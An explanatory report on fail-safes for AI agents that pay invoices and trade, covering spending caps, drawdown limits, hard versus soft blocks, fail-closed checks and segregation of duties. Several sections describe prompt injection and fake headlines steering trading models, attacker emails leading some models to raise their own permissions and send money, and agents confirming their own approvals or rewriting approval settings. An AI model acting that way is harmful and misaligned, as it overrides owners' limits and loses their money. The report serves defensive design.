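# Fail-safes for AI agents that move money: pause thresholds, time delays, segregation of duties and overrides

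## How an agent's transaction is carried out and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal someone has set. In finance, those actions include placing trades and paying bills, sometimes without a person approving each one. Banks and brokers already have controls that pause, delay, divide or stop transactions, but designed most of them for human staff and programs that follow fixed rules. An agent works out its own steps from a goal in plain language, so nobody can list in advance every payment it might try to make.

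*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a note for the International Monetary Fund, traces AI in payments back to a credit-authorisation program at American Express in the 1980s and to the neural networks that scored card payments for fraud in the 1990s. In those systems, a person still started the payment and the software assessed it. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) describes trading agents as broader in scope than older systems, which executed a rule or produced a forecast, because an agent can take in data, reason about it, form a strategy and execute it.

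### How many people let agents trade

Retail brokers opened their systems to agents in 2026. The comparison site Finder lists Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull among the firms that launched such products that year. Robinhood, a US broker, began letting customers connect agents from other companies in May. Robinhood (2026) reported that by 29 September more than 150,000 customers had opened agentic accounts, which are separate accounts that hold the only money the agent can reach. Agents were using the broker's tools almost 30 million times a day, or roughly 200 times per account, though a single use may be only a price lookup.

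The same announcement introduced agents inside the Robinhood app itself. Users could choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). A month later, on the 27 October earnings call, chief executive Vlad Tenev said agentic accounts held more than $250 million, according to the Chinese-language transcript in 金融界's *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

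These numbers are small compared with the rest of Robinhood's business. In its monthly operating data, Robinhood (2026) reported 28.7 million funded customers and $395.9 billion in assets at the end of September. About one customer in 190 therefore had an agentic account, and these accounts held around 0.06% of the assets, or roughly $1,700 each. Not every account trades unattended, because customers approve each trade by hand by default, although they can switch this off. Payments by agents are at an earlier stage. Davidovic and Tourpe describe adoption as limited. They say most products help people find and compare goods, and a person usually completes the purchase.

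### From instruction to finality

In one fictional transaction, a manufacturer tells its agent to pay approved supplier invoices on their due dates, and a $48,000 invoice from a castings supplier is due on Friday. In another, a broker's customer tells her agent to buy 40 shares of a company if the price drops to $50, a purchase of at most $2,000.

The agent first gathers the information it needs. For the invoice, this is the document itself, the purchase order and the supplier's bank details; for the shares, it is the current price and the cash in the account. The model then produces a decision by sampling from a range of probable outputs. Davidovic and Tourpe point out that the same prompt can therefore lead to a different result on another day. Developers can make the model more predictable by lowering the "temperature", the setting that governs this variation, but the model still does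 not follow a rule that an auditor could reproduce for each payment.

The model outputs its decision as a tool call, a structured request to another program with separate fields for payee, account number, amount and date. Robinhood's connection for outside agents uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to data and tools. From this point on, ordinary code can check the transaction reliably because it can read the $48,000 from the amount field and compare it with a limit.

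The order boundary comes next. It is the last point at which the deploying firm, the broker or the bank can check an instruction before it reaches a market or payment system. The invoice payment reaches this point just before the bank releases it, and the share order does so just before the broker sends it to a trading venue.

Past the boundary, the transaction is in flight, which means it has been sent but is not yet final. An instant payment is in flight for seconds, while a payment sent in a batch may take hours or longer. The customer's share order has a price limit, so it may wait at the venue all day, and she can cancel any part that has not yet traded. An order to buy at the going price usually trades at once.

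Finality is the point after which nobody can reverse the payment or trade without the recipient's consent or a legal process. US shares and cash normally change hands one business day after the trade, but the trade binds both sides when it executes, so the customer has no right to cancel during that day. Under narrow rules, exchanges cancel some trades made at plainly wrong prices. Otherwise, a customer who regrets buying shares can only sell them at the current market price.

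| Stage | Who can still stop it | Cost of undoing the $48,000 payment | Cost of undoing the 40-share order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The person who wrote it | None | None |
| Agent's decision | Whoever runs the agent, by ending its session | Some computing time | Some computing time, perhaps a missed price |
| Tool call | The software that receives the request, by rejecting it | Staff time to review and resubmit | A missed price if the review is slow |
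| Order boundary | The bank or broker, or the customer if the bank or broker has not yet sent it | Staff time, and a late fee if Friday passes | A missed price |
| In flight | The bank, if the payment system allows a recall; the customer or broker, for shares not yet traded | Fees and staff time, with no assurance of success | Little or nothing for the part not yet traded |
| Final | Nobody acting alone | Up to $48,000, plus the cost of pursuing it | Any fall in the price, plus trading costs |

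The cost of undoing a transaction stays low up to the order boundary and can then jump to the full amount. Davidovic and Tourpe base their main recommendation on this. They divide an agent's payment into three layers: forming the intent, authorising and controlling the payment, and settling it. They recommend confining the model's probabilistic reasoning to the first layer and using fixed rules for the other two. People set the rules, and a program applies them the same way each time. Davidovic and Tourpe present this as a design principle and do not claim that every existing system follows it.

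Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and the code released with seven of them. None of the seven releases enforces a position limit or a stop-loss (a rule that sells a holding once its loss reaches a set size) outside the language model. The releases also contain no working route for sending orders, so they are weak evidence about what brokers run. The lack of enforced limits matters more to developers who copy the designs and add the missing route.

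When a trade goes wrong, the customer normally bears the loss. Finder read the disclosures of all five platforms and found that each leaves the risk of investment decisions with the customer. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers US brokerage customers for up to $500,000 in assets that go missing when a broker fails, but it does not cover an unwanted purchase made through a solvent broker.

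### Where bad transactions come from

When a payment order is submitted, a bad one can look just like a good one, with an authorised sender, complete fields and enough money in the account. The fault arises earlier, and may be the agent's own mistake, manipulated input, or a faulty or overbroad instruction. A control that catches one of these may miss the others.

An agent can send the wrong amount by its own mistake, as a trading bot named Lobstar Wilde did in February 2026. Finder recounts that an OpenAI employee had built the bot, given it $50,000 and told it to "make no mistakes". Within three days of going live, it tried to send a stranger a small tip in cryptocurrency and instead sent its entire holdings, which by its own account were worth about $250,000. The instruction did not prevent the error, but a cap on transfer size, in code the bot could not change, would have. In the invoice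 example, the equivalent error is adding an extra zero or paying the same bill twice.

Manipulated input is harder to catch with a cap, because the amount may be ordinary. Suppose a fraudster sends the manufacturer a copy of the castings invoice with a different bank account on it. The agent pays the correct amount on the correct day, but to the fraudster. The company can detect the fraud by comparing the account on the invoice with bank details it obtained some other way.

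Wang and Saxena tested this in trading. They gave three language models a shareholding to manage and showed them a single fake headline, and all three sold the whole position. The models did the same when shown the fake press release that wiped $2.2 billion off Emulex's market value in 16 minutes in 2000, which had also led people to sell. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means planting text that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Wang and Saxena cite tests in which this still worked against models of the GPT-5 and Claude 4 generations.

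An agent can follow a faulty or overbroad instruction exactly and still produce a bad result. The manufacturer's agent is instructed to pay approved invoices when they fall due. If the castings arrived cracked and the purchasing manager is disputing the bill by telephone, the agent's instruction doesn't require it to wait. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, has raised a related concern. According to Finder, its 2026 report warned that a badly designed reward function, the score that an AI system learns to maximise, could lead an agent to make decisions that harm the investor.

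Investigators need records to tell these causes apart afterwards. Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, which helps them distinguish an agent's mistake from a bad instruction. To recognise manipulation, an investigator also needs to know what the agent had read.

### The controls

A pause threshold holds a transaction, or the whole agent, when size, rate, loss or abnormality reaches a preset value. It is meant to catch unusual transactions, such as an invoice with an extra zero. A time-delay lock imposes a wait between authorising a transaction and executing it, during which someone can cancel it if they notice an error after approval. Segregation of duties divides the work so that no single person or agent can both initiate and release a transaction. It is meant to prevent one party from completing a mistaken or fraudulent transaction alone.

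An override channel lets an authorised person lift a block, or force a stop or recall, outside the normal process. Firms need one for when the normal process produces the wrong result, such as holding a genuine payment on its due date.

The kill switch withdraws the agent's ability to make any transaction and, where possible, cancels its outstanding orders. It is meant for an agent that produces bad transactions faster than staff can reject them. A circuit breaker does a similar job automatically, halting activity when a measured value crosses a threshold. All of these controls have to act before the order boundary, except recalls and the cancelling of open orders.

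Controls also differ in how strictly they block a payment. If the manufacturer sets a threshold of $25,000, the $48,000 invoice trips it. With a soft block, the sender gets a warning and can dismiss it to proceed. With a hard block, the control rejects the payment, and someone other than the sender has to release the money through the override channel.

A soft block gives a human clerk a chance to recheck the payment. An agent processes the warning as more text, and if the payment tool accepts a "confirm" field, the agent can resubmit the same payment a second later. Some models may well stop and ask, but the company has no guarantee that they will, so a warning the agent can dismiss is a poor last defence for a payment that would be hard to recover. Robinhood's approval setting is a hard block on the agent as long as only the customer can change it.

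### When a control breaks

The manufacturer also runs a program that compares the bank details on each invoice with the supplier's record. On Friday morning that program crashes. If the system fails open, it sends the $48,000 without the check. If it fails closed, it holds the payment until someone repairs the program or checks the details by hand.

Failing closed, which means blocking payments when a check crashes, is usually the safe choice for a large payment to a new account, but it can make the payment late. Suppose that the contract charges 2% for lateness, or $960 on a $48,000 invoice, and that a payment to a fraudster would lose the full amount. On these made-up figures, failing closed costs less only if more than one unchecked payment in fifty would be fraudulent (960 divided by 48,000). Most companies would hope that their ordinary fraud rate is far lower, which seems to favour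 letting the payment through. But the rate may be higher during a crash, because a fraudster who knows that payments then go through unchecked can wait for a crash or cause one. Lateness, though, can cost far more than the fee if the supplier stops shipping and a production line stands idle.

The company can compromise by paying familiar suppliers whose details have not changed and holding payments to everyone else. The same problem is more acute with share orders. If the broker's checks fail and block orders by default while the customer's agent is trying to sell a falling stock, her loss grows for as long as the block lasts.

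A silent failure is harder to notice than a crash because the control stops working without alerting anyone. Suppose an update to the payment tool renames the "amount" field to "total". The threshold program still looks for "amount", finds nothing, treats the blank as zero and lets the $48,000 invoice through with every other payment. The log shows no errors and no blocked payments, just as it would in a week when no payment needed blocking.

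Extra controls add less protection when they depend on the same thing, because one fault can disable several at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, if the bank-details check and the employee who releases the payment both rely on the same supplier record, a fraudster who alters that record gets past both.

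## Setting the limits at which an agent must pause

The manufacturer in the earlier example set its pause threshold at $25,000, so the system holds the $48,000 castings invoice. The same threshold lets through fifty false invoices of $900 each and holds every large genuine bill until somebody checks it. To do better, the company has to choose what to measure, which program will enforce the limit, whether the sender can dismiss a pause, and who will deal with the held payments.

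### What to measure

The simplest limit is a cap on the amount of a single transaction. It stops a payment on an invoice with an extra zero, but not an agent that keeps repeating an ordinary payment. Suppose an agent with a cap of $1,000 per payment gets stuck in a loop and pays $1,000 every 10 seconds, and staff take 45 minutes to notice. It makes 270 payments worth $270,000, all within the cap. If the company also caps the total paid in any hour at $5,000, the payments stop within a minute and the company loses $5,000.

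The loss under a single-amount cap can reach the cap times the payments per minute times the minutes until someone notices (here, $1,000 × 6 × 45). A cumulative cap limits the loss regardless of payment speed or detection time, but only until its period ends. An agent capped at $5,000 an hour could still pay out $240,000 over an unattended 48-hour weekend, so the company also needs a cap over a longer period. Circle, which provides wallets for agents, lets owners set caps per transaction, day, week and month.

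The period also needs a definition. If the hourly total resets on the hour, an agent that malfunctions from 9:40 to 10:25 can spend $5,000 before ten o'clock and another $5,000 after it. A rolling total, which always covers the last 60 minutes, would limit the agent to $5,000 across the whole malfunction.

Payments that arrive together can cause a similar problem. Suppose the agent has $500 left in its budget and sends two $500 payments at the same instant. If the program checks both before it records either, both pass. *AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol for agents that pay in cryptocurrency, in which the program checks the budget and reserves the amount before it processes another request. Once a signed payment has left the program, the reservation stays in place because the agent could still broadcast the payment later.

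A rate limit caps the number of transactions in a given period, whatever their value. It adds little protection for the money if a cumulative cap is already in place, but it can reveal a fault sooner. If the manufacturer normally pays a dozen invoices a day, six payments in a minute suggest a fault, even if each is for a dollar, and are a good reason to pause the whole agent.

None of these limits catches the copied castings invoice with a changed bank account, so the company also needs a check on the payee's account number. AESP has a list of permitted recipients for this. It also has a "first payment" check, which holds a payment only if the agent has never paid successfully under that set of rules. After one successful payment, this check no longer catches payments to new recipients, so the company has to rely on the recipient list to stop them.

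Trading limits need two further measures, the worst possible loss on an order and the account's drawdown, which is its fall from its peak value as a percentage of that peak. Shares bought with the customer's own cash can lose no more than their purchase price, but some other trades can lose far more. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, lists drawdown controls among the standard risk functions of trading agents. If an account grows from $10,000 to $12,000, a 10% drawdown limit is reached when it falls to $10,800, while the customer is still $800 ahead.

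A drawdown limit catches a slow run of bad trades in which no single order looks wrong, but it acts only after the money is lost. The account still holds its shares after the agent is paused, and they can keep falling. The broker therefore has to decide in advance whether a paused agent may still sell. It must also adjust the peak when the customer withdraws money, or a $2,000 withdrawal will be counted as a trading loss.

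### Which program enforces the limit

An instruction such as "never pay more than $1,000" is not a control, because the agent will probably comply with it usually, but not always. The model processes the instruction alongside everything else in its context, including any text an attacker has planted. Coinbase tells customers who set a research budget this way that an instruction to the agent is not a limit Coinbase's servers enforce.

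A limit becomes a control when ordinary code compares the amount in the tool call with a stored number and the agent cannot change the code or the number. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examines OpenProphet, an open-source trading agent that does not meet the second condition because it keeps every guardrail in one object, which it can overwrite with a single call.

AESP explicitly requires that the agent reach the key that signs payments only through the program that checks the rules, and that it be unable to write to the storage where that program keeps its running totals. Wang acknowledges that a compromised agent with direct access to the signing functions could bypass every check. The program also reads the recipient and amount from the payment it is about to sign and ignores the agent's description, so an agent cannot get a $48,000 payment approved by describing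 it as $480.

Someone has to be able to raise a limit, and that process needs protection too. Circle emails the owner a one-time code before a new spending policy takes effect, which helps only if the agent cannot read the owner's email. Cobo's *spend limits* describes a stricter arrangement in which the limits stay fixed after the owner activates the agreement with the agent. AESP requires the owner to confirm a budget increase with a fingerprint or face scan.

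AESP also shows how an owner can raise a limit by accident. When several sets of rules apply to an agent, a payment goes through if any one set permits it. If an owner with a $1,000 cap adds a temporary $50,000 allowance for an emergency, the cap won't stop any payment that fits the new rules until the allowance expires. Limits also apply to each token separately, so an agent with a limit of $5,000 a day can spend $15,000 a day across three tokens.

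The account balance is also a limit. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes it as a hard ceiling on what the agent can ever spend. (x402 is a protocol through which agents pay for online services per request.) Fireblocks, which provides digital-asset wallets to companies, warns that its agent has no spending cap in its own code and that customers must set caps in a separate policy system. A low balance still limits spending if that system fails, but it suits small purchases better than $48,000 invoices.

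US brokers with direct access to a market already have to run some checks of this kind. Under Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted in 2010, they must apply credit, capital and erroneous-order controls before a trade, as Wang and Saxena summarise it. These controls do not replace the customer's own budget. A credit check establishes whether the account can pay for an order, so it would not stop an agent from spending a customer's whole balance on shares she did not want.

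A limit can also be too high to ever take effect. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes trading software with a default cap of $5,000 on a single order, tested so far without real money. The average agentic account at Robinhood holds about $1,700, so an account of that size would run out of cash long before an order reached the cap. The software also limits the fraction of the portfolio held in any one stock, and that limit scales with the account.

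### What 26 options-trading systems enforce

Wang and Saxena measured how often developers and brokers put such limits outside the model for agents that trade options, where mistakes can cost more than the amount of the order. An option is a right to buy shares (a call) or sell them (a put), usually 100, at a fixed price called the strike until a set date. The buyer pays a premium and can lose no more than that. The seller keeps the premium but must trade if the buyer uses the right, and can lose many times the premium.

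Six searches on GitHub, a site where developers publish code, found 765 different projects. A keyword filter cut these to 468, and reading them left 215 in which a language model takes part in an options decision. Most were very new, with 129 of the 215 appearing in the two weeks around a single programming competition.

Wang and Saxena could not practically score all 215 in depth, so they chose 26 systems, including some from outside the GitHub searches. They took all eight broker interfaces they found, both academic systems and all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. They added nine less popular projects to cover designs missing from the others.

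Each system was graded on 18 safeguards. A safeguard earned full marks only if code, configuration or platform policy enforced it outside the model. It earned partial marks if it depended on the model following an instruction (such as a rule in a prompt), if it was optional, or if the agent could clear it. The popular trading platform lumibot scored partial on 17 of the 18 safeguards and full on none.

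Of the 26 systems, 22 can place orders, and ten of those enforce a limit outside the model on every order. Wang and Saxena count mandatory human confirmation as a limit, alongside caps on size, value or loss. Three of the ten require a person to approve every order, and no numerical cap appears in the published evidence for those three.

The sample also inflates the total. Six of the ten with an outside limit are less popular projects, which Wang and Saxena picked for variety and do not treat as representative. Among the broker interfaces and popular projects, where they scored every one they found, only 4 of 15 have such a limit.

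Seventeen of the 26 can execute a trade with no mandatory human step. Ten of these have no approval step. In the other seven, the agent can get past the step on its own, the step is off by default, or the operator can turn it off. At tastytrade, for instance, the agent can supply the required confirmation itself.

Thirteen systems, including six of the eight broker interfaces, can incur a loss with no upper bound. The OKX, Public and Webull interfaces have this exposure and also lack both an approval step and an outside limit. Webull's code includes controls on the value and quantity of an order, but neither of the programs that check option orders calls them, which is a silent failure of the kind described earlier.

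These grades are based on documents and published code, so a broker may run safeguards that it has not described, or may have switched off some that it has described. One person did the initial scoring, with help from a language model for 13 of the systems, and no second person scored the systems independently. Wang and Saxena did not attack any running system, and they found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent. The study therefore supports a claim about what these systems permit, but does not show how often they go wrong.

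### Why a size limit is not a loss limit

Wang and Saxena work through a bull put spread, a trade for someone who expects a share price to hold steady or rise. The agent sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95. It collects a net $1.00 per share, or $100 for a contract covering 100 shares.

If the share price falls to zero, the buyer of the first put makes the agent pay $100 for each worthless share. The agent uses its own put to sell those shares for $95 each, so it loses $5 per share, less the $1 it collected. Its maximum loss is ($5 − $1) × 100 shares, or $400.

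If the agent leaves out the second put, it still has to pay $100 a share, but nobody has to buy the shares from it for $95. The maximum loss is now (100 − 1) × 100, or $9,900, almost 25 times as much. (This calculation keeps the $1 premium unchanged. In practice the agent would collect somewhat more, because it no longer pays for the second put, so the riskier order would bring in more cash on the day.)

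A cap of one contract per order allows both versions, and so does a cap on the cash the agent spends, since neither version costs any cash at the start. The result is worse with calls, because an agent that sells a call without owning the shares may have to buy them later at a price that has no upper limit. This is the unbounded loss in the study's count of 13 systems.

People have made this mistake without software. Wang and Saxena describe a fund that sold uncovered options on natural gas. After the price jumped 18% in 2018, the fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

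Before placing an order, the system should calculate the worst possible loss from the order's parts and reject the order if that loss is unlimited or exceeds a cap. The calculation is exact and does not require judging what the agent read. This matters because an attacker can mislead a model with true statements. For example, "The protective put expires worthless in most months" can be true and may still persuade a model to leave out the put, and a filter that looks for false or malicious text would not catch it. Only 4 of the 22 systems that can place orders calculate and enforce a maximum loss.

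Wang and Saxena recommend applying the test to each part of an order as well as to the whole, because a spread becomes dangerous if the sold put trades without the bought one. A broker that followed this literally with a $1,000 cap would also reject the safe $400 spread, since the sold put alone risks $9,900. One of the projects in the study avoids this problem by submitting the spread as a single order, so that neither put can trade without the other.

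### What happens to a blocked transaction

Soft blocks can fail even with people. In 2022, a Citigroup trader dismissed warnings before placing a mistaken order. An agent can resubmit within a second, so a limit that protects money should be a hard block on the agent, and only a person should be able to make an exception.

Some software uses both kinds at different levels. In Pishehvar's application, a language model reviews each proposed trade. If the share price has moved 6% to 10% over ten days, the reviewer flags the trade for the user, and at 10% or more it blocks the trade. The program recalculates the percentage and overrules the model if the two disagree. If the reviewer crashes, trades continue without it. Pishehvar calls this fail-safe because the reviewer can only restrict trades, but in the terms used here the check fails open. The user's approval and the fixed caps then have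 to catch any trade the reviewer would have stopped.

A hard block can either reject the transaction or hold it for review. Cobo immediately denies a transfer above the per-transaction cap. Coinbase refuses the order and reports how much of the limit remains. AESP instead holds the payment in a queue on the owner's device. Rejection often suits a share order, because the price will have changed by the time anyone reviews the order. A hold suits an invoice, because the company still owes the money.

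Agents can respond unhelpfully when a payment is rejected or held. An agent whose $48,000 payment fails under a $25,000 cap may send two payments of $24,000. It may not be trying to evade the rule, since splitting a task that is too large is normally sensible. A cumulative cap for each payee prevents this. An agent that receives no update about a held payment may send it again, and a reviewer could then release both copies. For Coinbase's x402 payments, the agent can give each payment an identifier and reuse it on every retry, so that the system can recognise the duplicate.

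The company also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews a held payment. The program should reject the payment when the hold expires, because if it approved by default, an attacker could just wait out the hold. Before releasing an old payment, the program should repeat its checks, since the supplier's bank details or the remaining budget may have changed.

### How tight to set the limit

A tighter limit stops more bad transactions but also more good ones, and someone has to review them all. Suppose a payment company handles 10,000 transactions a day, of which 5 are bad. Its rule catches 90% of the bad ones and holds 1% of the good ones. On an average day, the rule holds 4.5 bad transactions and about 100 good ones, so only about 4% of the held transactions are bad. At 5 minutes per transaction, the reviews take nearly 9 hours.

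The rule is accurate by ordinary standards, but good transactions outnumber bad ones by about 2,000 to 1, so even a small error rate on the good ones fills the queue with false alarms. The table compares three settings for the same invented company.

| Bad transactions caught | Good transactions held | Holds per day | Share of holds that are bad | Review time per day | Bad transactions missed per day |
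|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 504 | 0.9% | 42 hours | 0.5 |
| 90% | 1% | 104 | 4% | 8.7 hours | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.1% | 13 | 23% | 1.1 hours | 2 |

The first row uses Wang's proposed target for AESP of blocking at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or referring at most 5% of legitimate ones. At the 5% limit, an individual whose agent makes ten payments a day would be interrupted needlessly every other day. A business making 10,000 payments a day would need more than five full-time reviewers.

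The choice between the second and third rows depends on how much a bad payment costs. If an hour of review costs $60, the third setting saves about $460 a day but lets through 1.5 more bad payments, so it is cheaper only if the average bad payment loses the company less than about $300. The company can also use both settings, applying the strict rule to large payments and new payees and the loose one to small payments to suppliers it has used for years.

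Reviewers also get worse as the queue grows. Someone who has approved 25 good payments for every bad one expects the next one to be good too. Wang warns that an attacker could exploit this by triggering perhaps 50 review requests in half an hour, which would leave the owner 36 seconds for each. AESP gives requests urgency levels and deadlines but doesn't limit how many an agent can generate. A sensible addition would be a pause threshold for the number of holds, so that an agent that trips its limits ten times in an hour stops altogether.

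Before switching on a rule, a company can run last year's payments through it to estimate how many good payments it would hold. The share of bad payments it would catch is harder to estimate, because the records show only the ones that somebody discovered. The agent may also pay at different times or in different amounts from the staff it replaced, so the company should repeat the test on the agent's own payments after a few weeks.

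### Which limit would have stopped Lobstar Wilde

The bot Lobstar Wilde, which in February 2026 sent a stranger its entire holdings instead of a small tip, is a useful test of these choices. Finder attributes the transfer to a misread instruction. Another, unconfirmed theory is that the software misplaced the decimal point when it converted the tip into a number of tokens.

A cap on single transfers of $100, for example, would have blocked the payment, as would a daily cap or a required minimum balance. A rate limit would not have stopped it, because it was a single transfer. A check on new payees would have held the payment, but also every other tip to a stranger. A drawdown limit based on the current balance would have tripped only when the wallet was empty.

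The starting balance would not have capped the loss either. The owner gave the bot $50,000, and the bot reported losing about five times that, which was possible because its holdings had grown. A starting balance limits losses only if the owner regularly moves the gains elsewhere.

If the decimal theory is correct, a program that enforced a $100 cap using the bot's faulty conversion would also have valued the transfer as a small tip and allowed it, which is a common-cause failure. Limiting each transfer to 1% of the wallet avoids this because the program can compare the tokens leaving with the tokens held, without converting either number into dollars.

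Finder concludes that the safeguards it recommends to investors, including spending limits, would not have stopped this transfer, because the bot was not a customer of the platforms Finder reviewed and nobody had time to react. The first reason is sound. The lack of time matters for notifications and activity feeds, but a preset cap does not depend on anyone reacting.

### What the platforms offer

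Coinbase publishes the most detailed limits among the retail platforms considered here. When it launched its service for agents, it promised a maximum trade size and spending rules "soon". Customers can now set a maximum for each order and for all orders in a rolling 24 hours. The company's servers check every new or edited order. The check fails closed, meaning that the servers refuse an order subject to a limit if they cannot work out its value. A limit of zero pauses all the agent's orders, but the agent can always cancel an order.

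Coinbase does not cap an agent's orders unless the customer sets limits. It values an order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so an order at the market price can cost more than the estimate. The limits do not apply to closing a position, so an agent can get out of a falling market, but a manipulated agent can also close a position of any size. Transfers between the customer's own portfolios are exempt too. No tool can withdraw money from Coinbase, except through x402 payments of up to 5 USDC each (USDC is a digital token worth about a dollar) to a fixed list of data providers.

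Robinhood relies on separate agentic accounts and default trade approvals. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* lists both controls but no dollar cap on a trade. According to *Trading with your agent*, an outside agent can place trades without confirmation if the customer has told it to. Finder reports that Robinhood was still rolling out enforced approvals for outside agents in stages. The separate account limits what an agent can spend, but according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can still see the balances, account numbers and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

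American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Robinhood's agentic trading accounts have hard spending limits. The article may have confused the accounts with Robinhood's credit card for agents, a separate product. Robinhood (2026) announced that customers can choose to set monthly limits on the card, and InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* adds that they can also choose to approve every charge. Robinhood's own trading pages are a better source on the trading accounts.

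Webull offers less separation. Finder notes that Webull's agent connection goes straight to the customer's main account, and that the company's disclosures mention no separate account. If the other checks fail, the whole main balance is exposed.

| Platform | Limits the customer can use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coinbase | Value per order and per rolling 24 hours | No cap on orders until the customer sets one |
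| Robinhood, trading | Separate balance, approval of each trade | An agent can trade up to the full balance once approval is off |
| Robinhood, card | Monthly limit, approval of each charge | Both are optional |
| Fireblocks | Value per transaction, limits on the pace of spending, funded balance | The agent's own code has no cap, so a missing policy rule leaves only the balance |
| Circle | Value per transaction, day, week and month | The emailed code protects little if the agent can read the owner's email |

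None of the Coinbase or Robinhood settings described here caps how far an account can fall from its peak value. So on either platform, an agent that makes many small losing trades can stay within its limits for weeks, and the customer has to notice the decline herself.

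## Separating initiation, approval and release

The manufacturer's $25,000 threshold holds the $48,000 castings invoice, but the hold does little good if the agent can lift it. The agent might be able to approve its own payment, or to edit the bank details that a reviewer will compare with the invoice. Companies have long used segregation of duties to stop staff from doing this. It is harder to tell whether agents' duties are separate, because one agent can act through several user accounts, and two agents may run on the same model and read the same forged invoice.

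### Listing the duties

A payment involves six duties, and the company starts by writing down who holds each one. The list for the invoice might look like this.

| Duty | Holder | What the holder could do by misusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a payment | The agent | Ask for payment of a false invoice |
| Change payee data | A purchasing clerk | Redirect genuine payments to another account |
| Approve | The finance manager | Pass a false invoice that someone else proposed |
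| Release | A payment program with access to the bank | Send money that nobody approved |
| Reconcile | An accountant who compares bank statements with invoices | Hide a bad payment |
| Change limits | The treasurer | Remove the need for approval |

Every person or program that initiates, approves or releases payments needs its own user or machine account, with credentials that no other person or program can use. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) applies this rule to agents that manage cloud infrastructure, giving each a separate identity with short-lived credentials. The rule also suits payments, because if the agent and the payment program shared a password, either could release money.

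The company then checks whether each identity, on its own, could get money to a new account while everyone else did their jobs honestly. Honest colleagues can still fail to stop a theft if they act on false data.

An agent that can both propose and approve payments fails this test. So does an agent that can propose payments and change limits, because it can raise the approval threshold to $50,000 so that the castings invoice needs no approver.

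A party that can change payee data can divert a payment without any other power. It can replace the castings supplier's account number with a fraudster's and wait for Friday, when the agent proposes the genuine invoice, the manager approves the correct amount and the program releases the payment. A change of bank details therefore needs its own check by a second party, such as a colleague who phones the supplier on a number from an old contract. Reconciling doesn't move money, but a party that can both pay and reconcile can hide a theft and repeat it.

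By design, payments below the threshold never reach an approver. The agent proposes them and the program releases them, so only the cumulative caps and the payee checks limit how much money the agent can lose.

The list should include powers that an identity could acquire as well as those it already has. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a personal trading agent that ran on a practice account from August to October 2026 and could propose changes to its own trading strategies. Each strategy file also contains a setting for whether orders need the operator's approval. If the agent could change that setting when revising a strategy, it could let itself trade without approval. A code review found this flaw before release, and the program now rejects any revision that changes the setting. Only the operator can change the trading caps, the choice of model and the access keys.

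### An agent with a person's permissions

The quickest way to connect an agent is to let it log in as an employee, but this gives it all of that employee's permissions. Suppose the manufacturer's clerk and its finance manager both connect the same agent to their accounts. The payment software prevents people from approving payments they proposed by comparing user names. The agent proposes paying the invoice under the clerk's name and approves the payment under the manager's. The names differ, so the software allows the payment, even though the same agent proposed and approved it.

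An employee who is not allowed to approve payments can also get around that limit by asking an agent that is. Security engineers call this the confused-deputy problem. Podala Narasimha proposes allowing an action only when both the user and the agent have permission for it, and recording both names in the log. An agent that can only propose payments then cannot approve them, even when its task comes from a manager who can approve payments of $100,000.

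Giving an agent access to email can undo this separation, because services such as Circle send their approval codes there. *I-HITL* (2026) reports an experiment in which attackers' emails frequently led agents running on Qwen and DeepSeek models to raise their own permissions without the user's approval so that they could send the attacker money. The GPT and Claude models and a recent Gemini model largely resisted.

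After the researchers notified Circle, the company added a warning against giving an agent access to the inbox that receives the codes. Users may ignore the warning for convenience. Even if they follow it, *I-HITL* notes, an agent with a terminal or browser might find stored credentials and open the inbox anyway. It is safer for the owner to confirm on a separate device, which the agent's computer cannot operate.

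### When two agents count as two parties

Because human review is slow, a company may want a second agent to approve what the first one proposes. Suppose the first agent gets 1% of payments wrong, or 100 out of 10,000. If the second agent misses 10% of those errors, 10 bad payments go through. If it misses 60% because it is prone to the same mistakes as the first, 60 go through.

The same checker could miss 10% of the errors that engineers plant to test it and 60% of the first agent's real errors. Suppose 55 of every 100 real errors come from a confusing invoice layout that the checker misreads in the same way. It misses all 55, plus about 5 of the other 45. A company that tests the checker only on planted errors would expect 10 bad payments per 100 errors and get 60. It would learn more by testing the checker on mistakes the first agent has actually made.

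*Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) reports a small experiment in which proposers and checkers failed on the same case. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model, each operated a cryptocurrency wallet through ten tasks, six of which contained text planted by an attacker. Both models ignored a forged invoice with the attacker's address, but both proposed a deposit into a fake bridge (a service for moving tokens between blockchains) they found in documentation. In a scripted version of the same deposit, two variants of a checker that relied on a language model allowed it, while a fixed list of permitted recipients blocked it.

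That is a single scenario, so it doesn't show how often checkers fail. The agents also knew they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful than they would be with real money. Still, it shows how a good first agent can make its checker look worse, because any attack that reaches the checker has already fooled one model and is therefore more likely than average to fool another. The Opus model resisted five of the six planted texts, while Haiku resisted only three and, by its own account, tried to follow two more that a safety filter blocked.

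Two agents count as two parties only if neither can use the other's credentials, change the other's instructions or supply all the evidence the other relies on. If the first agent writes the summary that the second approves, the second never checks the invoice. The table compares four possible approvers for the castings payment.

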